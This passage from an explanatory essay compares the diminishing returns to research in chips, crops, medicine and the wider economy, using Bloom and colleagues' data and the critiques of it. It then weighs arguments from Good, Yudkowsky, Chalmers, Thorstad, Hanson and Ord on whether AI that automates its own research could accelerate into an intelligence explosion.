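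| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold | None given |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold | None given |

On the wider measure, cotton is the only case in the table where research became more productive. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but keeping them rising took far more research. In medicine, American regulators approved about as many new drugs a year as before, while companies spent much more to find them. Research productivity for drugs fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

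Bloom and colleagues also counted the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided them by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the result fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But research productivity for cancer had been rising in the decade before 1985, so research in a field can get easier for a time before it gets harder.

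To see whether these industries were typical, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" examined publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, staff or market value as a rough measure of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of them.

Research productivity has fallen in chips, as it generally does in other industries. It fell by 6.8 per cent a year, compared with a little over 5 per cent in the economy as a whole, so on this measure alone computing looks worse than average.

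### From research productivity to β

The fall in research productivity is so steep because chips improved so much. It measures how much harder research gets each year, whereas β measures how much harder research gets each time the technology doubles. The number of transistors on a chip doubled almost 22 times between 1971 and 2014, so an increase of about 14 per cent in research effort with each doubling compounded to an 18-fold increase.

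When a technology grows at a steady rate, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips this is about 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, which is more than 3. The figure for the economy varies with the version of the data. The 2017 paper gives 3.4, while *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.1 and keeps 0.2 for chips.

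In the economy, where β is 3.1, each doubling of the technology multiplies the effort needed for steady growth by 2^3.1, or about 8.6. In chips, where β is 0.2, each doubling multiplies it by only 1.15. After ten doublings, steady growth would take about two billion times the original effort in the economy, but only four times in chips.

These figures assume that parallel research wastes nothing (λ = 1), which Bloom and colleagues chose partly because economists don't agree on a better value. The choice makes little difference here. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β of about 0.1 for chips, but each doubling would still multiply the effort needed by 1.15. The returns to research, r, would also stay at about 5 for chips, compared with about 0.3 for the economy.

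The listed companies fall in between, with β ranging from 0.9 to 1.8. Sales and market value are poor measures of technology, so these figures are less reliable than the ones for chips or crops, but they suggest that 3.1 may be high for a typical industry. Even the lowest value, 0.9, is more than four times the figure for chips.

### Why chips improved so easily

Chips improved so quickly partly because funding for research on them grew. Nearly every industry uses computers, and Bloom and colleagues think that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make ever more research worth paying for. But growing research effort explains only a small part of the speed of progress. If that effort had grown just as fast with a β of 3.1, the transistor count would have grown by about 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 32 years instead of every two.

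Miniaturisation is the most obvious cause of the low β. A manufacturer that learns to print finer lines improves every transistor on the chip. Transistors lie side by side on a surface, so halving the line width fits four times as many into the same area, which is two doublings of the transistor count. Farming has no equivalent, because shrinking corn plants doesn't make a field yield more food.

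Another possible cause is *modular design*, which lets engineers change one part of a product without disturbing the others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this mathematically. In the model, a technology consists of components, each with a cost. An engineer tries a new version of one component, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it, and keeps the new version only if the total cost falls. When many components depend on one another, a saving in one is likely to raise costs elsewhere, so most attempts fail.

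In this model, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(d\*γ). The *design complexity*, d\*, is the number of components affected by a change to one component, including that component, provided this number is the same for every component. The parameter γ describes how hard it is to improve a single component. When γ is 1, halving a component's cost halves the chance that the next attempt will improve it.

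If each attempt counts as one unit of research, the model's d\*γ is the same thing as β. The values below are illustrations.

| Components affected by each change (d\*) | Difficulty of improving one component (γ) | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 times as much |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |

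A technology in which each change affects three components could have a β close to the economy's. Making it perfectly modular would lower β to 1, which is still five times the figure for chips. Since d\* can't be less than 1, the model can produce a β of 0.2 only if the components are unusually easy to improve. Modularity also fits chip design better than chip manufacturing. Designers can reuse standard blocks of circuitry, but a factory has to make hundreds of steps work together, and much of the increase in density came from improvements in manufacturing.

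This model describes trial and error and leaves out what engineers learn from science. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), from Christopher Magee's research group, criticises it and similar models for this omission. The paper also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which electronic circuits evolved towards set goals. Complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity. A technology with many useful intermediate designs should therefore be easier to improve than one that requires a large jump, and there have been useful chips at almost every size.

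A third cause is distance from physical limits. A power station that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity cannot double its efficiency twice, because that would take it above 100 per cent. Bloom and colleagues mention the speed of aeroplanes as a case where β may be large. Early transistors, by contrast, were tens of thousands of times as wide as the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms, which left room for many halvings. This room may partly explain a low β in the past, and if so, β should rise as the room runs out. The standard formula can't represent such a rise, because it keeps β constant.

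The data on chips end in 2014, so applying a β of 0.2 to the chips of 2025 and 2026 means extrapolating by more than a decade. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged talk of a slowdown when they wrote, but remarked that there always seems to be such talk. If research effort kept growing by 6.8 per cent a year while the growth rate of the transistor count fell by half, β would settle at about 0.4. The growth rate would have to fall to about 2 per cent a year for chips to have the same β as the whole economy. Manufacturers now also join several chips in one package, which adds transistors to a product without shrinking any of them, so the size of the slowdown depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per product.

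Chip research is physical work, so its low β can't be explained by working only with software, and it shows that physical innovation doesn't always have steep diminishing returns. Genome sequencing, which has also become vastly cheaper, may be another physical field with a low β. The β for AI software can't be inferred from the 0.2 for chips and has to be estimated separately.

### The choice of unit

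Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. In 2014, chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times as productive. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, the same data imply that they became one-eighteenth as productive.

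Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the research, similarly calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. It argues that doubling the density of a chip already 32 million times as dense as in 1970 is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so the need for 25 times as many researchers is hardly surprising.

Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey and colleagues that ideas have no natural unit. They use percentage growth because exponential growth has raised living standards for more than a century. They add that if a technology grows by only a fixed amount each year while research grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

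This is a reasonable defence of the calculation but a weaker defence of the title. "Ideas are getting harder to find" suggests that a researcher has fewer useful thoughts than before, which the data on chips don't show. Bloom and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Both ways of counting are consistent with a β of about 0.2, so the choice between them matters less for the comparison between industries than it seems to. In the standard model, the amount one researcher adds to a technology in a year is proportional to A^(1−β), which for chips is A^0.8. If *A* rises 1.16 million times, A^0.8 rises about 70,000 times, close to the figure that Guzey and colleagues calculate. Whenever β is between zero and one, a researcher adds less in percentage terms as the technology advances but more in absolute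 terms.

Corn has a β well above one, so its researchers have become less productive on both measures. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have grown by a roughly constant number of bushels a year. Research on corn seeds grew 23-fold over the same decades, so the bushels added per researcher must have fallen by about as much. Measuring progress in fixed amounts therefore makes computing look even more exceptional.

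Another problem with units is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip may not be worth as much as doubling crop yields. If a chip's usefulness grows only as the square root of its transistor count, then β measured in usefulness is 0.4. But only an extreme adjustment would remove the difference between chips and the economy. Given an 18-fold increase in research, β for chips would match the economy's 3.1 only if chips became about two and a half times as useful between 1971 and 2014. β is below 1 as long as they became more than 18 times as useful, which is hard to doubt for anyone who uses them for computation.

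The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) allows a fairer comparison because it measures several industries by total factor productivity. Bloom and colleagues also replace the graduate income figures with two alternatives, in case graduates have become less able on average as more people go to university. With these changes, β is 0.3 for chip manufacturing, 1.5 to 2.8 for agriculture and 2.5 to 2.6 for the whole economy. A doubling multiplies the necessary effort by about 1.2 in chip manufacturing and about 6 in the whole economy. This gap is smaller than the one between 1.15 and 8.6 but still very large.

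Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. They are right that it is a poor one, because it can fall during a decade of invention. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was 5 per cent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. It also misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia.

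But the effect on β is limited. If technological progress in the economy had been twice as fast as the statistics suggest, its β would be about 1.5 instead of 3.1. For β to be 0.2, progress would have to have been about fifteen times as fast. The crop figures don't rely on total factor productivity, and most are above 3. An OECD review also reports that broader measures of US agricultural progress show a slowdown that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain.

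The choice of unit causes the most trouble in medicine. Bloom and colleagues give no β for it because they count drugs or years of life, not percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues argue that each additional year of life expectancy probably takes more ideas than the last, since the risk of dying rises steeply with age. On that assumption, they calculate that medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

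The count of new drugs is also a weak measure because much of the spending goes to trials, so longer or stricter trials raise the cost of each drug even if chemists find molecules as easily as ever. The evidence that chips have milder diminishing returns than crops is therefore much better than the evidence that they have milder diminishing returns than medicine, the comparison most people have in mind when they discuss AI.

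### Miscounted research

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that chip research grew 18-fold. They start with a correction that Bloom and colleagues had already tried, counting only the share of each company's research that goes into semiconductors. In the 2010s, only about a tenth of Intel's patents were for semiconductors. The correction reduces the growth in research effort to 8-fold.

They then suppose that half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves 4-fold growth in chip research. If the most talented engineers moved to software companies, the average chip researcher might produce only a quarter as many ideas as before, which would cancel that growth. Finally, if ageing companies make it twice as hard to turn an idea into a product, ideas have become easier to find.

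They offer this as an exercise and think it extremely unlikely that research productivity in chips stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues reply by asking whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 2005 as in 1975.

These corrections would damage the claim that research productivity is falling everywhere, but they mostly support the claim that chips are an exception, because less growth in research means a lower β. The exception would be weaker only if the research effort of the same companies and engineers had in fact grown much more than 18-fold. The table gives β for several possibilities, with the transistor count growing at 35 per cent a year throughout.

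| What counts as chip research, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort | β |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of Bloom and colleagues | 18-fold | 0.19 |
| Only the share of research that concerns semiconductors | 8-fold | 0.14 |
| Half of that growth, as Guzey and colleagues suppose | 4-fold | 0.09 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 |
| Ten times the growth of the main estimate | 180-fold | 0.35 |

Intel alone is a misleading measure, because in 1971 it was a tiny company that did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Yet even its 347-fold growth gives a β of only 0.39.

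The last row is relevant to *spillovers*, the ideas that one field gets from research in another. Chip makers have benefited from optics, chemistry and materials science, and the figures leave out most of what those fields spent. Bloom and colleagues respond that outside ideas would make research productivity appear to rise, whereas they found that it fell. Spillovers would undermine this finding only if they had been greater in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they were.

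That response works for their purpose but doesn't settle the comparison with other industries. If chips received increasing help from research outside the industry, they would appear easier to improve than they were. But for β to reach 1, all the research that contributed to chips, inside and outside the industry, would have to have grown more than a millionfold, as the transistor count did. Including optics and chemistry could not plausibly bring the growth close to that. Other industries also receive spillovers, so correcting the estimates for every industry might not change their order.

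### Harder ideas or harder growth

A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes the general finding that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. The average number of patents per unit of research has been rising. The relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker has been fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

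Patents vary enormously in importance, and companies may be filing more of them for smaller inventions. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which the US Census Bureau published in 2025, addresses this concern in part, since it found little evidence that all firms share a long-run decline in high-quality patenting. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established companies now do more research to defend their market position than to improve their products.

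If growth slowed for reasons unrelated to research, the economy's β is too high, because the calculation counts the slowdown as a fall in research productivity. But this can explain only a small part of β. The economy's research productivity fell 41-fold. A 23-fold increase in research effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

The two studies are also easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Suppose that each patent takes no more research than the last, and that a firm's output per worker grows in line with the percentage growth in its patents. To keep growing at the same rate, the firm needs more new patents, and so more research, every year. A positive β means that steady growth requires increasing research, so β can be positive even when individual ideas are no harder to find.

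On this interpretation, β depends on how many ideas a doubling takes as well as on how hard each idea is to find. Chips could then have a low β even if ideas for improving them are not unusually easy to find, because one better way of printing a transistor improves billions of transistors.

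## What changes when research improves the researcher

Chips have a very low β, yet for more than forty years they improved at a roughly steady pace instead of accelerating. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones but did not supply more engineers. The claim about feedback is that the pattern of progress changes once the product of the research can do the research.

### Good's argument, step by step

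I. J. Good made this argument in one paragraph in 1965, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes in full. It has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose there is an *ultraintelligent machine*, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it.
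4. The better machine could do the same, and so could its successors.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good implies step 4 without stating it. The step is reasonable if each machine also has enough time, money and equipment.

Step 5 does not follow from the others. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original machine, the next is 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the original. If instead every successor is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build, intelligence grows at a steady rate, like savings at fixed interest. For progress to accelerate, the improvements must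 get larger or come sooner, and Good gives no reason in that paragraph to expect either.

### The threshold

In the standard model with no duplication (λ = 1), a technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to *R* × A^(−β).

If research effort *R* stays fixed, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so the next doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

Now suppose the technology supplies the effort one for one. This would happen if AI software that was twice as efficient ran twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and if the research needed nothing else. *R* is then proportional to *A*, which gives:

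growth of A / A = constant × A^(1−β)

Each doubling now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long. The table shows both cases for β = 0.2 (chips), β = 1 and β = 3.1 (the whole American economy). The last two columns assume the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling relative to the last, fixed effort | The same, with full feedback | Tenth doubling, fixed effort | Tenth doubling, full feedback |
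|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 3.5 years | 2.5 days |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 512 years | 1 year |
| 3.1 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 250 million years | 490,000 years |

Full feedback halves the figure in every row. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling would otherwise take less than twice as long as the one before, which means β is below 1. Without feedback, progress still slows at a β of 0.2, though gently. An explosion therefore needs both feedback and mild diminishing returns.

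β also determines the total research that it takes to reach a given level of technology, which is roughly proportional to A^β. At the threshold, reaching twice the level takes twice the total research.

The one-for-one assumption matters as much as β. If doubling the technology raised research effort by only 41 per cent, for example because experiments did not become more plentiful, β would have to be below 0.5. If research is duplicated, β must similarly be below λ. But effort could more than double if better AI had better ideas as well as running in more copies. Ord notes that models of this kind describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also direct its research towards becoming smarter whenever that was more productive.

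### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of *k* new ones, after accounting for neutrons that escaped or were absorbed without splitting an atom. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, a rate that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of them emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction thus depends on how long each round takes as well as on how many neutrons it produces.

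Yudkowsky thinks AI could have a *k* well above one and reinvest its gains quickly, mainly by improving its software and using existing computers, since waiting for new chip factories would be too slow. He notes that an investment returning 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year. Compounded hourly, the first investment grows more than 6,000-fold over the year.

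His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, he argues, the later step should have taken much longer. He calls this version incredibly oversimplified, but believes that a more careful one reaches about the same conclusion.

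The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a more efficient brain could have saved energy by shrinking. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better-designed brains made additional brain tissue more valuable. The growth was only fourfold, which counts against the view that every small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

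This is reasonable evidence that nothing blocked progress on the way to human intelligence, but weaker evidence for an explosion. In the standard model, natural selection plays the role of a roughly fixed research effort. Yudkowsky reads the evolutionary record as showing that intelligence rose in proportion to cumulative selection, or moderately faster. Proportional gains from fixed effort mean a β of 1, and moderately faster gains mean a β somewhat below 1. So his reading puts self-improvement at the threshold or modestly past it.

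Even this assumes a unit for measuring intelligence, which nobody has. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers are almost certainly different. He also discusses a selection bias in the evolutionary record, since there are no observers on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve.

His other argument is that past economic growth may be a poor guide to growth once the intelligence doing the research can itself be improved. Every invention so far has come from human brains of about the same size and design. People used the gains from farming, science and computing to make better tools, but could not use them to make their brains larger or their neurons faster.

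Yudkowsky borrows this point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, the American central bank tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, relying on a trade-off between the two observed in past data. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a measured relationship may fail when the conditions behind it change.

Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as such a relationship. Computing power doubled about every 18 months while human engineers worked at a constant speed. If the engineers themselves ran on the computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9 and the one after that 4.5, so computing power would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky offers this as a hint that progress would speed up, not as a forecast. The calculation assumes a β of zero. With the measured value of 0.2, the total would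 be about 42 months, so diminishing returns as mild as those for chips barely change the result. The result depends far more on the assumption that factories would keep pace with faster engineers.

The warning is a good one for forecasts that extend Moore's law over calendar time. It applies less to estimates of β, which already separate the difficulty of the research from the number of people doing it. But those estimates are still based on research done by humans. Part of the difficulty may come from human limits, such as the years a scientist needs to learn what earlier scientists discovered. If so, AI researchers could face a lower β in the same field.

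### Proportional improvement

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close the gap in Good's argument with the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that when a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other such systems always rises in proportion. If the thesis is true and one machine can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the second can design a third that is 10 per cent more intelligent still, and so on without end.

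The thesis implies that the improvements don't shrink, but not that they accelerate. If every generation takes equally long, intelligence grows at a steady percentage rate, as in the row of the table where β is 1 and feedback is full. But Chalmers thought a 10 per cent increase would probably lead to a significantly larger increase in the next generation. His evidence was that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

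The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

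Both objections are sound. They don't refute the proportionality thesis, but they leave it with very little support. The word "always" also makes it a strong claim about machines that don't exist.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find in AI research, as they do in other fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In his view, artificial researchers would face the same scarcity, though he grants that they would cope better with large amounts of existing knowledge. His evidence includes the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips, and he argues that even slightly diminishing returns would seriously slow progress when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

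However, the feedback also compounds. With the β of chips, steady growth requires four times as much research effort after ten doublings. A technology that supplied its own research effort would by then supply about a thousand times as much as it did at the start. If AI research resembled chip research, Thorstad's evidence would therefore support acceleration. His objection requires a β above 1, which falling research productivity doesn't by itself imply.

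Thorstad is more convincing about how long acceleration could last. The hypothesis he attacks requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would take many doublings, and β might rise along the way. Amdahl's law also applies, and he needs only one process that resists speeding up to defeat a claim about unlimited growth. But AI could go through ten accelerating doublings and then stall, which would refute the hypothesis as he states it and still be an extraordinary event.

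### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that self-improvement is special. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 blog posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson writes that tools have always helped people improve other tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improves together especially quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. By his count, at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

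Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, in private, until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows is the work of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart was far ahead of his time, his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

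Yudkowsky answered in the comments that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, which seems right. Engelbart's inventions made programmers somewhat more productive, but people still had to do the programming. In the standard model, his inventions raised *A* a great deal but hardly changed *R*, so there was no reason to expect acceleration. AI that can do research raises *R* directly, and a very large number of copies could be the community that finds the thousands of small insights, though they would still lack the experience of a large community of users.

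Hanson's argument is stronger against the possibility of a small team overtaking the rest of the world than against acceleration across a whole industry. Hanson himself forecast, in another 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, that the economy's next mode of growth would have a doubling time of a week to a month.

### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet similarly objects that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, yet it advances steadily instead of exploding. Yudkowsky considers a similar argument about the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested the proceeds of their discoveries. If such reinvestment produces only steady growth, machines might not change the pattern.

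Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet is that none of the gains from research went into building better brains. A more direct answer is that growth stayed steady only because of large inputs from outside the loop. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet the economy grew no faster. Governments and companies paid for the extra researchers, who came from a growing and better-educated population rather than from the technology itself. Chollet describes a weak loop that needs a constant supply of new people, so we can infer little from it about a loop that produces its own researchers.

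Human population growth is an older example of a feedback loop that accelerated. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, which covers about a million years. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth accelerated. According to Thorstad, a famous 1960 model extrapolated this pattern to an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

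This history supports the claim that feedback can produce acceleration, over a very long period and with ordinary human brains. It also warns that the loop can break even when people have not run out of ideas. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to ever faster population growth.

### How much intelligence a doubling of computing buys

Another objection is that even if AI systems do the research, each improvement may not make them much better at it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's rating.

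Suppose designing AI is like playing chess, so that the speed at which a machine improves its successor depends on the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of a million units would then make progress only twice as fast as one with a thousand. Over a long time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. In the standard model with full feedback, linear growth corresponds to a β of 2, so logarithmic dependence corresponds to a β slightly less than 2. That value is possible and lies between those for chips and for the whole economy, but evidence from chess can't establish it.

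The same chess games show diminishing returns when skill is measured in Elo ratings and none when it is measured by the odds of winning. Ord explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of these odds, which rise tenfold with every 400 points. If a program gains points at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent are therefore growing exponentially. Neither scale measures how much research a system gets done in a month, which is the useful measure for self-improvement.

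The objection also doesn't account for copies. Once an AI is as good as a human researcher, a laboratory with twice the computing power can run twice as many of them. This doubles the amount of thinking done in research, even if the same computing power would have made a single AI only slightly smarter. Thorstad asks whether anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on the best chips increased. Few people would, but an explosion of efficiency doesn't require intelligence to grow that much. The logarithm is therefore a much weaker objection to runaway growth in the quantity of thought than to runaway growth in its quality, where it remains a serious one.

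Ord points out that much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited computing, present methods might leave AI poor at work that a program can't check. Efficiency could then grow explosively in some kinds of thinking while AI remained less capable than people at others.

The writer Ramez Naam bases a similar argument on *computational complexity*, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose that designing an intelligence of level *N* takes *N*² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, at level 2, could then design one of level 1.4, only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself instead, producing an AI 100 per cent as intelligent with almost no work.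 If research then built on that copy, Naam's assumption would again amount to a β of 2. The AI's intelligence would rise by the same absolute amount each year, rather than exploding or falling.

Gwern also argues that the existence of computationally hard problems doesn't imply that AI will be weak. Theorems about complexity often concern exact solutions in the worst case, while a good approximation is usually enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard intractable problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also add up. By their ratings, a leading chess program of 2016 would have won about 94 per cent of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Finally, an AI that faces a harder problem can use more computing power.

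These are good reasons to believe that complexity theory does not keep AI close to the human level, but they don't show that progress would accelerate. Acceleration depends on how much harder each level of intelligence is to reach than the last, whereas an efficient approximation makes every level easier to reach. Using more computing is also not an option in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed.

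### The time needed to go round the loop

The threshold calculation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery sped up the research immediately. With full feedback and a β of 0.2, the doublings in the table shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about two years and four months. Other models behave the same way. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

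Ord calls growth of this kind *singular*. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, since the model should stop matching reality before then. In a 2026 paper, he examines what singular growth would require and finds it harder to achieve than the continuous models suggest.

In practice, feedback comes in rounds, because researchers use one AI system to develop the next, and the new system can't contribute until it is ready. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is finite, however large each one is.

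Ord proves that growth is singular only if two conditions hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to more than any limit. For example, if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so growth is never singular, even if each round multiplies intelligence by an astronomical factor. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster, the total time becomes finite, and even small, shrinking improvements can then produce singular growth.

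The table gives a simpler example, in which AI doubles in capability every round and the first round takes six months.

| Time for each round | Improvement after 12 months | Improvement after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Halves each round, but never below one month | 16-fold | About 65,000-fold |
| Halves each round, with no minimum | Rises without limit | None defined |

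Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from decades for a new method of printing chips, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for better *scaffolds*, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. The very short loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains if nothing else changed. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's preference for fast reinvestment, because investments that produce gains within an hour may not be able to keep producing them.

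The delay could matter early. With full feedback, a β of 0.2 and a first doubling that lasts a year, the fourth doubling takes about 2.3 months, less than the roughly three months that Davidson and colleagues give for training a leading model. From then on, research in the continuous model gets help from AI models that are still in training. Some improvements don't require a new model, so this is not a hard limit, but it suggests that the smooth curve becomes unreliable after only a few doublings.

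Ord's result keeps the threshold and still allows dramatic acceleration. He describes a plausible sequence in which AI first improves at the pace of human research, then accelerates as machines take over the work and shorten the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes very fast but steadily exponential, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year, which he considers enough to be dangerous.

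He also warns that returns measured over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't prove it or rule it out, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. Close to the threshold, small measurement errors make a large difference. With full feedback, a β of 0.9 makes each doubling about 7 per cent shorter than the last, while a β of 1.1 makes it about 7 per cent longer. By the twentieth doubling, the first process would be running nearly four times as fast as at the start, and the second nearly four times as slowly.

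## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Researchers use the record of human research on AI software to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They then assume that r would be the same if AI systems did all the research, since nobody can yet observe how quickly the software would improve in that case.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose research consists of writing papers, and doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 2 papers the first time, 6 the second and 18 the third. The cumulative number of papers soon triples with each doubling of efficiency, which makes r about 0.63. If the doublings instead took 2 papers, then 3, then 4.5, r would be about 1.7.

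### From growth rates to r

The real record is too patchy to follow from one doubling to the next, so researchers often divide one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

In the standard model, growth stays steady only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/β. The method therefore doesn't need separate values for λ and β.

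*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort. At these rates, efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 every year and research staff by about 2.4. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold.

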